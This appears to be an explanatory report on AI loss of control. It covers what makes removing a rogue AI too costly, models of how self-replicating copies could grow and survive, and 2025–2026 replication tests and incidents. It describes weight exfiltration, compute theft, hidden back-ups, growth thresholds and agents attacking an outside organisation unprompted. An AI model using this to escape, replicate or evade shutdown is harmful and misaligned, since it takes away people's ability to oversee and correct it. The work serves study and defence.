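# When regaining control from a misaligned AI would cost too much

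## What it means for control to be too costly to regain

Loss of control is a situation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside the control of any person or institution. It could last because nobody has a way to stop the system, or because every way of stopping it would do more harm than people are willing to bear. For example, copies of the system might spread across so many computers that removing them would mean shutting down much of the world's computing. The system might also control weapons, so that trying to remove it would lead to a destructive conflict.

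The usual worry is about a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can start with ordinary training errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing them that the systems' answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

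Neither experiment produced a rogue AI, an AI system operating outside human control, because the researchers could switch their systems off. A rogue AI is not necessarily misaligned, since a person could instruct a system to escape control.

### Weights, running copies and back-ups

Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but making an exact copy of the file takes little more than storage space and transfer time.

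Each time a computer loads the weights and executes the model, it creates a running copy. A running copy can answer questions and, given the right software and permissions, take actions such as sending messages or writing code. A popular AI service has many running copies at once, often in different data centres. They all need compute, which means processing hardware and time on it. A back-up is a stored copy that is not running. It is easy to overlook because it can do nothing by itself and needs no power, but it becomes a running copy once someone or something starts it.

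Unplugging a machine stops only what that machine is running. To remove a rogue AI for good, people would have to stop every running copy outside their control and also deal with the back-ups from which new copies could start. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, uses the term "(self-)exfiltration" for the way a model's weights might first get out. The term covers the transfer of weights out of secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Self-replication goes further, because the AI also sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help.

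### Where the idea came from

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trace the fear of losing control of machines to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing. Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* briefly describes both routes sketched above. It defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, without specifying who controls it. Bengio noted that an AI on one computer could potentially copy itself to any number of others to which it had access. He also called for fewer weapons in the world, partly because rogue AIs could use them.

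The essay describes the AI systems of its time. Bengio wrote that none of them was dangerous enough to escape control, and that the language models had little or no agency.

Bengio's follow-up, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, addresses the objection that an AI could simply be unplugged. It points readers to Oliver Sourbut's overview, *Can't we just unplug it?*, which grew out of a meeting where policymakers asked Sourbut that question. The obstacles Bengio lists include how fast an AI could gain power, how hard this would be to notice, how easily software can be copied, and self-replication. The last obstacle is dependence, since some people may rely on the AI's services and so have a motive to resist turning it off. Unlike the others, this obstacle would remain even with a perfect technical method for finding and stopping every copy.

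### How current definitions treat recovery

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or ...". The 2025 edition instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the older phrase left unclear whether a case counts if recovery is extremely difficult and costly but still possible. Such a case counts under the 2026 definition. The 2026 report also limits its discussion to what it terms active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine control by their own behaviour. It sets aside passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand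 over so many decisions that they no longer have control.

The European definition is broader because it has no condition about regaining control. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Following the Code is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to meet binding rules. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission begins enforcing them a year later.

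Read literally, the European wording would cover some small mishaps, and Stix and colleagues give two examples. A coding AI wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In neither case could the user "reliably direct" the system. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters cannot have meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. This seems right. The drafters address recovery elsewhere, in a list of features that can contribute to a systemic risk. One of these features is that the changes are permanent or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. So the European text, too, groups changes that are extremely hard to repair with changes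 that cannot be repaired.

Stix and colleagues propose three grades instead of one definition:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain, like the deleted database.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. One of their illustrations is an AI that people can stop only by shutting down or replacing critical servers.
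- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

To set the boundaries between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold for national-level events that the researchers took from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were classed as bounded, four as strict and none as deviation.

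The grades are useful, but they rest on a weak measure of how hard an AI is to remove. Stix and colleagues describe each scenario by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), but they use the same dollar figure for both. They acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent. As a result, their graph cannot distinguish a disaster that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can end. Some cases also fall between the grades. If people could contain an AI but never do because it would cost too much, the event is bounded in principle but permanent in practice, even though it may fall far short of extinction.

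### Three reasons an AI might stay

"Extremely costly or impossible" joins two different situations, and a third often gets mixed in with them.

Sometimes people try every method they have for removing the AI, and enough copies survive for it to start again. Being willing to sacrifice more would not help in that case, because people would need a new method.

Sometimes a method of regaining control would work but do too much harm. Imagine that a rogue AI's copies share machines with hospital records, payment systems and the software that balances power grids. Switching off all those machines would eliminate the AI, but the people in charge decline to do it. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists running on computers that humanity would not turn off among the things an escaped AI might do.

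Sometimes the sacrifices a method requires are acceptable, but those who must act cannot agree to use it. Writing about AI regulation in general, Bengio and colleagues observe that AI systems built in one country often operate in others and may cause harm in still others, and that negotiations among governments with different priorities can take a long time. If removing a misaligned AI required twenty governments to act in the same week, they would face the same difficulties with much less time to resolve them.

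All three cases look the same from the outside because the AI is still there, but they need different remedies. If no method works, researchers need to find new ones. If a method works but costs too much, it helps to find a less costly one or to depend less on the machines that would have to be shut down. If governments cannot agree, they need a treaty, a way to share the burden, or an authority that can decide. A government that mistakes a high cost for impossibility may stop looking for ways to reduce the cost.

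### Weighing the loss against the cost of removal

A simple comparison makes "too costly" more exact. Let L be the loss people will suffer if the AI stays, q the chance that an attempt to remove it succeeds, and C the harm that the attempt itself does to people, apart from any retaliation by the AI.

If people do nothing, they lose L. If they make the attempt, they pay C for certain, and with probability 1 − q they fail and lose L as well. Their expected loss is then C + (1 − q) × L. That is smaller than L exactly when

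q × L > C.

If, purely for illustration, L = 100, q = 0.5 and C = 30 in arbitrary units, the left side is 50, which exceeds 30, so the attempt is worth making. It lowers the expected loss from 100 to 80. If C is 60 instead, trying raises the expected loss to 110, so it is better to leave the AI in place, even though an attempt would still have an even chance of success.

A low chance of success, q, can make an attempt not worthwhile, just as a high C can. With L at 100 and C at 30, the attempt stops being worthwhile once q drops below 0.3. Methods that raise q may also raise C. Targeted removal means finding and deleting or switching off the copies one by one while the rest of the world's computing keeps running. It keeps C low, but searchers may miss copies, which lowers q. A technological reset means deliberately disabling networks, power or computers across a country or the world. It may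 raise q, and it certainly raises C. On this reasoning, people should pick the method for which q × L exceeds C by the most, and make no attempt if q × L doesn't exceed C for any method.

The comparison simplifies a good deal. It treats removal as all or nothing, but an attempt that destroys most copies might reduce the loss without ending it. Any retaliation would be an additional cost. L, q and C can also change over time, so a decision not to act this year need not be final.

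It also leaves out who pays. Suppose that the loss of 100 would fall equally on ten countries, 10 on each, while the whole removal cost of 30 would fall on the one country that hosts the data centres. For the ten together, the attempt is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of 50 at a cost of 30. But the host country would pay 30 to avoid an expected loss of only 5, so the attempt is too costly for it, and it has good reason to refuse unless the others compensate it.

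The comparison is even harder to apply to extinction. If L is infinite, even a tiny chance of success justifies any finite cost, so the comparison cannot guide a choice. A finite figure also gives odd results. Stix and colleagues set the top of their scale at about $550 trillion, though they stress that the boundary of existential catastrophe on their graph is illustrative. Taken literally, that figure would justify paying up to $275 trillion for an even chance of saving humanity, but no more. Bengio takes the looser position that the size of a possible harm should count alongside its uncertainty, and that a plausible but vague scenario calls for more investigation, not dismissal. That is sensible advice about research, but a government could not use it to decide how many deaths from a blackout to accept in order to lower a risk of extinction that it cannot measure.

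Experts also disagree about L. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues survey find human extinction plausible. Others think such catastrophes are implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The House of Lords Library, the research service of the British parliament's upper house, notes that the effects would depend on the system's powers and objectives, and that some experts see an existential risk if an AI gained control of weapons or financial systems. Two governments could therefore agree on every technical fact about a removal and still disagree about whether to go ahead. With q at 0.5 and C at 30, a government would act if it put L at 100 but not if it put L at 40. More evidence might bring their estimates closer, but a misaligned system might give false information or conceal what it is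 doing, in which case both governments would be estimating L from evidence that the AI had helped to shape.

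## How copies of an AI system could spread and survive

An AI becomes hard to remove in this way only after it has spread widely. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, splits the process into stages: the weights leave the developer's control, the system obtains compute, the number of running copies grows, the copies avoid shutdown, and harm follows. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes set out these stages in November 2024 as the rogue replication threat model (an account of how a particular harm could come about).

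Other researchers divide the process similarly. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) sorts 201 test tasks for AI agents into obtaining resources, getting model weights out, replicating onto new compute, and persisting there. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares METR's work with similar threat models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and self-replication is a core ability in all of them.

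### From escape to harm

How easily the weights can get out depends mostly on whether anyone is guarding them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the first stage is complete on the day of release. With other models, a thief or the model itself would have to move a very large file out of secure storage. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, notes that some companies have begun to add safeguards against this.

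The system then needs compute, which it could pay for or take. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists making money as one of the abilities involved in autonomous replication. Criminals already take compute through cryptojacking, the unauthorised use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) suggests that misaligned agents could use other people's computers in a similar way to run more agents.

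As Crawley and Tanaka stress, a population of AI copies grows only if new copies appear faster than existing ones stop running. Copies stop running when they use up their computing budget or lose access to a machine, or when a machine's owner finds them and switches them off.

An AI system can avoid shutdown only if some copies keep running while people look for them. Grey and Segerie expect selection to make this more likely, as copies that are better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference replace the others. But selection requires differences that copies can pass on, and identical weights provide none. The differences would have to come from further training or from the instructions and notes each copy carries. The argument is therefore stronger for agents that rewrite their own instructions than for weights that never change.

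A population of AI copies that funds itself through fraud does harm from the start, while one that only uses idle machines may do very little. The amount of harm depends on what the copies can do and how many there are.

People could also help at any stage, for money or out of conviction. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats the deliberate release of a self-replicating agent as a separate threat from replication on the agent's own initiative, which faces additional barriers. After a deliberate release, though, the person responsible may be unable to recall the copies, and the problem of removing them is then the same in both cases.

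### Three kinds of copy

AI systems differ widely in what they must copy and what they need to run afterwards. The main possibilities are large models that need data-centre chips, small models that run on cheap devices, and agents that copy only their instructions and memory and rent someone else's model.

**Large models.** A model's size is usually given in parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some leading models may have more than 5 trillion. At one byte per parameter, that is five terabytes, all of which the chips must hold in fast memory to work at a useful speed. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts the fast memory of systems built on Nvidia's older data-centre chips at between 0.6 and 1.4 terabytes. Holding five terabytes would therefore take at least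 four of the systems with the most memory or nine of those with the least, plus extra memory for the model's work in progress.

A large model would be the most capable kind of AI to escape, but also the easiest to deprive of hardware. Relatively few places have the right machines, which are expensive and use a lot of power, and their operators can cut off a customer. Nolan adds that data centres make it easier for developers to monitor their models and shut them down, but this applies to copies in the developer's own data centres. If a copy were running on hardware rented from another company, the developer could not shut it down directly, and the other company would first have to realise what its customer was running.

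**Small models.** A model with a few billion parameters can run on much less powerful hardware than a large model needs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of the AI company Anthropic split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran a piece of it.

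Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the model produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), so an answer of 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes. Better hardware would run the same model much faster, but small models would still be limited in what they can do. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Smaller models are weaker still. When Saxton gave a model with one billion parameters a list of three household devices it was allowed to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

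Nobody could shut down a whole population of small models from one place, because each copy would sit on a device with its own owner, who might never check it. Manufacturers could fix the vulnerabilities that let the copies in, which would protect many devices at once, though not the cheap ones that no longer get updates. Slow copies would also give defenders more time.

**Agents that rent a model.** An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and pursue a task over many steps. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a free program of this sort that anyone can download. Each OpenClaw agent has its own set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, which hold its instructions and personality and distinguish it from other agents. If the agent copies these files to another server, starts the program there and connects it to a company's language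 model, it has created a second agent without copying the model's weights.

In this arrangement, the agent has the least to copy and the best abilities, since it can be as capable as any model it can rent. But it depends on other companies, so the model provider can refuse its requests, the hosting company can close its server, and payment firms can block its money. According to the essay, shutting the agent down could be anywhere from simple to very hard. It becomes hard if the agent can change providers or fall back on an open-weight model running on hardware that no single company controls. When the essay was written, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long, so a few companies were in a strong position to intervene, though that position weakens as open-weight models improve.

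As long as such an agent relies on a company's model, the company can still cut it off, so the agent is not fully outside human control. The essay therefore compares these agents to computer viruses and predicts that they will cause scams, spam and wasted computing rather than a takeover.

The three kinds differ in size, which greatly affects how they can be transferred. The times below assume a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second.

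| What has to move | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, 5 trillion parameters at one byte each | 5 terabytes | 46 days |
| Large model, 1 trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 9 days |
| Small model, 26 billion parameters at one byte each | 26 gigabytes | 6 hours |
| Small model, 1 billion parameters, compressed | 768 megabytes | 10 minutes |
| An agent's instructions and memory | 50 kilobytes | Under a second |

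### Why back-ups are different

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about one terabyte, so a back-up fits on a single ordinary drive, and a hundred such drives would fit in a suitcase. Running the model takes more fast memory than many data-centre systems have. The supply of systems with enough memory therefore limits how many copies can run, but puts almost no limit on the number of back-ups.

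People can notice a running copy of an AI by its electricity use, the chips it occupies and its network traffic, but a back-up on an unplugged drive gives none of these signs. The back-up also doesn't need an income, so cutting off the AI's money would shut down running copies but not affect the back-ups.

However, a back-up does no harm until someone or something starts it. If no running copies remain and nobody wants to bring the AI back, the back-ups may go unused until the drives fail. A back-up also lacks anything the AI learned later. Unless it includes the AI's notes as well as its weights, the restarted copy will not know what the other copies had done.

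Open-weight models make back-ups harder to eliminate, because the file on a public download site can serve as a back-up for any rogue copy of that model. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine and carries or fetches a model, could download the weights again from such a site. Lawful users also have the file on their computers, so deleting every back-up would mean taking the model away from people who may depend on it.

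An agent that rents its model has very little to back up. If its files total 50 kilobytes, one terabyte can hold 20 million copies of them. The files are useless without a model to run them, so it makes more sense for defenders to focus on the models.

### How fast a population could grow

If nothing gets in its way, a population that doubles at regular intervals follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d),

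where N₀ is the number of running copies at the start, t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time. Back-ups do not count towards N. Zhou and Freeman expect that small models spreading over household devices would have a doubling time of days, which is slow for malicious software.

Suppose an AI system has 100 copies and that number doubles every 4 days. Defenders who take 20 days to respond would face 3,200 copies, 32 times the original number. If they took another 20 days, the number would multiply by 32 again, to 102,400.

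The doubling time is the net result of copies appearing and copies disappearing. Crawley and Tanaka separate the two. In the simplest version of their theory, each copy tries on its own to add others, and the population changes according to

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ).

Here τ is the length of one round of attempts, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of copies that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of existing copies lost in each round. (This q has nothing to do with the chance of successful removal in the earlier comparison.) The population grows if κq is greater than μ and shrinks if it is smaller. When it grows, the doubling time is

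d = τ × ln 2 / (κq − μ).

Suppose a round lasts one day, a quarter of attempts succeed and each success adds one copy. If 7.7% of copies disappear each day, the population doubles about every 4 days, as in the example above. If defenders raise the daily loss to 20%, the doubling time rises to 14 days, and 100 copies become about 740 after 40 days instead of 100,000. At a daily loss of 30%, the population falls from 100 to about 14 over the same period. Defenders can therefore stop the growth without finding every copy, provided they remove copies faster than new ones appear. This is much easier than removing the AI for good, because a few surviving copies can start multiplying again once defenders ease off.

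Crawley and Tanaka are more interested in what happens when copies work together. They assume that a larger group can search for opportunities more thoroughly, so that its chance of success p rises with its size:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β).

N_ref is the size of a group that someone has tested, p_ref is that group's chance of success, and β measures how much the copies gain by collaborating. In one example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, while the population needs a success rate of 20% to make up for its losses. With β set at 0.035, a small gain, each doubling of the group lowers its chance of failure by about 2.4%. Even so, the success rate reaches 20% at about 463 copies. The population dies out below that number and grows above it, although no individual copy is more capable. A laboratory that tested only 16 copies would wrongly conclude that the system could not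 sustain itself.

The values in this example are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka say their theory does not show whether any current population is near such a threshold. If such thresholds exist, they could also help defenders. In the example, cutting a population from 1,000 copies to 400 would put it below the threshold, and it would then shrink without further effort unless someone restarted enough copies from back-ups.

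### What bends the curve

Exponential growth cannot last. If the 100 copies kept doubling every 4 days, there would be 107 billion of them after 120 days, about 13 for every person on Earth. Crawley and Tanaka deliberately leave scarcity out of their equations, but they note that κ would have to change with the size of the population if compute or access ran short.

A standard way to include scarcity is to give the population a ceiling K, the largest number of copies that the available resources can support:

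dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/K), with r = ln 2 / d.

When N is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, growth slows to a halt. With a ceiling of 200,000, the population in the example reaches about 3,150 after 20 days, compared with 3,200 under exponential growth, and about 68,000 after 40 days, compared with 102,400. The curves are so close in the third week that people counting copies could not tell from the count alone whether the population would level off at 200,000 or at 20 million.

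The maximum number of copies depends on the size of the model. Hardware limits the number of large models, because each running copy needs several expensive machines that paying customers also want. Small models can run on far more devices, but they would spread to the least protected ones first, and the remaining devices would have better defences or too little memory.

The need for money also slows growth. If a copy earns $600 a day, pays $500 a day for compute, and needs $2,000 up front to start another copy, it must save for 20 days, however quickly it can transfer its weights. Income from scams or online piecework will probably fall as more copies compete for the same victims or jobs. A copy that takes over other people's machines doesn't pay for compute, but it can lose the machines if the owners notice.

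If a one-terabyte model takes 9 days to cross a slow home connection, the number of copies cannot double every 4 days over such connections. At one gigabit per second the same transfer takes a little over two hours, so bandwidth matters much less between well-connected data centres. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would also probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic, according to security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Neither bandwidth nor monitoring slows an agent that copies only 50 kilobytes, but its provider's usage limits constrain it.

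The number of machines a capable AI could use can also grow, because some become useful to it each time developers publish a small model that does what only a large one could do before. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small open-weight models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. GLM-5.2 is a larger model that completed the whole replication process in their simplified tests.

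### Could escaped copies reach a dangerous scale?

Many people who accept that an AI could copy itself still doubt that the copies would have much effect. The copies would be short of chips, since cloud companies and governments could tighten the rules on selling and renting them as soon as they saw a reason to. Defenders could also notice a population large enough to do a lot of work. Developers would keep releasing better models and running them on far more hardware. These models would take the jobs that the escaped copies needed for income and help defenders find the copies. An expert named Watkins told Live Science that self-replication by something as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, was "not currently feasible" because of the resources it would need.

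This argument is convincing about scale, at least for large models. To compete with a major AI company, escaped copies would need a sizeable share of the world's data-centre chips, and it is hard to see how they could get that share unnoticed or keep it afterwards.

An AI can survive on much less computing power than it needs to compete. A few dozen running copies would use a negligible share of the world's computing power, but if they were in separate groups in different countries, removing them all would require finding every group and getting cooperation from governments with little interest in the problem. Ordinary malware has survived this way without any intelligence. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites Emotet, a malicious program that agencies from eight countries attacked together in 2021, seizing servers and making arrests. Within a year it was spreading again. Emotet had human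 operators who could rebuild it from what survived, and it is less certain that an AI could do the same alone.

The argument that newer models would leave the copies behind has weak points. Crawley and Tanaka count a newly started open-weight model as an addition to the population, even if it is not an exact copy of the others. A population that can switch to newer open-weight models need not become obsolete, though it would stay behind the best closed models. The argument also depends on lawful developers continuing to improve their models. If governments paused AI development because they thought it too dangerous, the escaped copies would keep improving. They would start from a low base and have little hardware, but the gap could narrow during a long pause.

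The objection and the reply could both be right, because escaped copies could be too weak to pose a serious threat and too scattered to eliminate. In the earlier comparison, L, the loss if the AI stays, would then be small. People might tolerate never regaining control of the copies, as they tolerate computer viruses, because removing every copy would cost more than it saved.

A small population of copies is dangerous mainly because it could grow or improve. Better open-weight models would make each copy more capable, and a country that rented out chips without asking who was using them or why would allow more copies to run. Either change would raise L after the copies had spread, when removing them would cost more than at the start. A government that waits for clear evidence of harm avoids spending resources on copies that would never have mattered, but risks facing a much larger population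 if the copies do turn out to matter.

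## What tests and incidents show about AI systems copying themselves

Researchers have tested self-replication on closed networks, for example by checking whether a model can set up a working copy of itself and whether that copy can make another. These tests show what AI systems can do when someone tells them to replicate. No researcher is known to have let a system spread freely to see how far it would get. In the summer of 2026, developers and testers also disclosed incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests. These incidents show how some systems behave when nobody is watching closely, but none is known to have left a copy running outside human control.

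### The first tests

In 2025, Pan and colleagues published replication tests of an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The task was fairly easy because the agent already had direct access to the computer that was to receive the copy and did not have to break into it. The agent moved its own weights there and started them 70% of the time, according to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

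RepliBench, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered more of the process. Black and colleagues tested five advanced models on its tasks and found that none could fully replicate itself, though the models were getting better at parts of the process. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but the standard was generous. It required a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which a model can meet by succeeding in only 7% of single attempts.

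Success on individual tasks is also weak evidence that a model can copy itself from start to finish. RepliBench scored its tasks separately and did not test whether a model could do them in sequence. If a model had a 50% chance of success in each of the benchmark's four areas, it would succeed in all four in a row only about 6% of the time.

In tests by the AI Security Institute, AI systems' success rate on replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that the consequences of self-replication could range from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and may be especially difficult to reverse.

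The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, when this was roughly the state of the evidence. It reported that some experts believed AI systems would never have the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control. Later results have made that much harder to believe about replication, which is only one of those abilities.

### Breaking in and copying in a single run

In May 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published the first test that combined breaking into a computer with copying a model onto it. Its researchers put an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable server on the same closed network. They gave the agent one instruction, which was to break into the server and set up a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

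The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other closed models could not, because the agents had no access to the weights on the developers' computers. Those agents instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. The 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how often it could spread a different model.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success over all runs |
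|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The relevant success rate depends on who is behind the attempt. The higher figure is the better guide to deliberate misuse, because a criminal can rephrase a request that a model has refused or train an open-weight model not to refuse.

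Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4, but over a similar period companies loosened their safety policies on autonomous replication. Anthropic's 2026 policy drops it from the list of abilities that call for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

Palisade then tested whether copies could make further copies. Against the first server, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs it did not refuse. Copies of it succeeded in 9% of runs against a second server and 6% against a third. Palisade started each stage from a saved working copy. If each copy had only one attempt and the outcomes were independent, all three stages would succeed about once in 1,000 tries.

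In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain. The researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one instruction to an agent on the Canadian machine. The model spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help, and the researchers stopped it there. This shows that a chain is possible but not how often an attempt would succeed.

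Every target was much easier to attack than a typical company server. Each had one simple weakness, lacked the usual layers of defence, and kept login details where real applications rarely keep them. The agent also knew its target's address, and the target always had suitable chips and enough storage. Palisade's researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with such chips.

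Under the growth condition from the previous section, the spread of copies depends heavily on how often they find a suitable server. Suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour, which fits the 30 to 60 minutes that replication took, and 6% of attempts succeed. Suppose also that owners find and remove half of all copies within ten days, the typical time companies take to detect an intrusion. If a suitable server were always available, the population would double about every 12 hours. If only one search in 100 found one, copies would be removed faster than new ones appeared, and the population would die out. The break-even point is about one search in 20, but nobody has measured how often real searches would succeed.

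In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that a rogue AI could soon become impossible to shut down because it would be able to copy itself to thousands of computers. In the same article, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring. His criticism applies more to the success rates than to the finding that a model can install itself on a machine once it has broken in. Most earlier models had failed at that step. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies.

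Older computer worms such as WannaCry relied on vulnerabilities chosen in advance, so defenders could stop them by repairing those vulnerabilities. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) presents a worm that no single repair would stop, because it works out a separate attack for each machine it meets. The worm runs an open-weight model on the computers it has already taken over.

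Individual attacks by such worms often fail. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts the success rate for a full attack in one worm test at about 37%. Clark finds this rate concerning but low enough for the test to be useful in measuring future models. A worm can spread despite many failures if it can keep attacking and nobody removes its existing copies.

### Small models and household devices

Palisade's method needs servers with data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether small models could do without them. Their October 2026 study for Anthropic contains two sets of experiments that are easy to confuse.

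The hardware experiments tested whether models would run on cheap or unfamiliar devices. One was the experiment described earlier, in which people, not an AI, divided a model among 15 television boxes. In another, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a second small model working on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Nolan reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45% to as much as 84% when models left notes for later copies. The argument about selection among copies requires that copies can pass on improvements, and such notes are one way for copies with identical weights to do so.

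The study also estimated the computing power of a large network of hijacked devices. At its peak, a criminal network called Kimwolf controlled more than 2 million devices, many of them cheap television boxes. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports the researchers' calculation that a network that size could run about 133,000 copies at once, with 15 devices to a copy. Together, the copies would have only as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which cost between $100 and $160 an hour to rent at the prices in Palisade's study. A small company can rent more computing power than that, though an AI on millions of household devices would be very hard to remove.

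The replication experiment used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, set up to imitate Android devices. GLM-5.2, the larger open-weight model mentioned earlier, had to find the machines, copy a model with 8 billion parameters to each and start it. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models in the experiment completed the process.

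GLM-5.2 was too large to copy itself onto the imitation devices, so it directed the work from a separate server. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers call their result an upper bound because the machines had an open connection that required no login. Saxton quotes the researchers as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

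Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. The researchers' own software had launched the programs and told them to spread, and the programs did not have to break into the machines. Kurtzer is right that this was not self-replication in the strict sense. But the study mainly tested whether a model could handle the installation work on unfamiliar devices, and having open access does not make that work easier.

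Palisade's results differ from Anthropic's, probably because the targets were different. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could not complete all the steps in sequence, yet five months earlier, in Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B had completed them and had also broken into the servers. Those servers had powerful chips that ran standard software, while the imitation television boxes had little memory and required more improvisation.

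The researchers' rough estimate that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 was still unresolved in early December. There appears to be no public report yet of a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer passing the same test. A model that passed would still need to break into real devices and run on them without a separate server.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In all these experiments, people told the models to spread. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company although nobody had asked them to.

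On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking puzzles. To solve a puzzle, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Some puzzles were impossible because of design mistakes. Most of the agents that later misbehaved, about 95% according to the Cybernetic Forests essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, ran on the same model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

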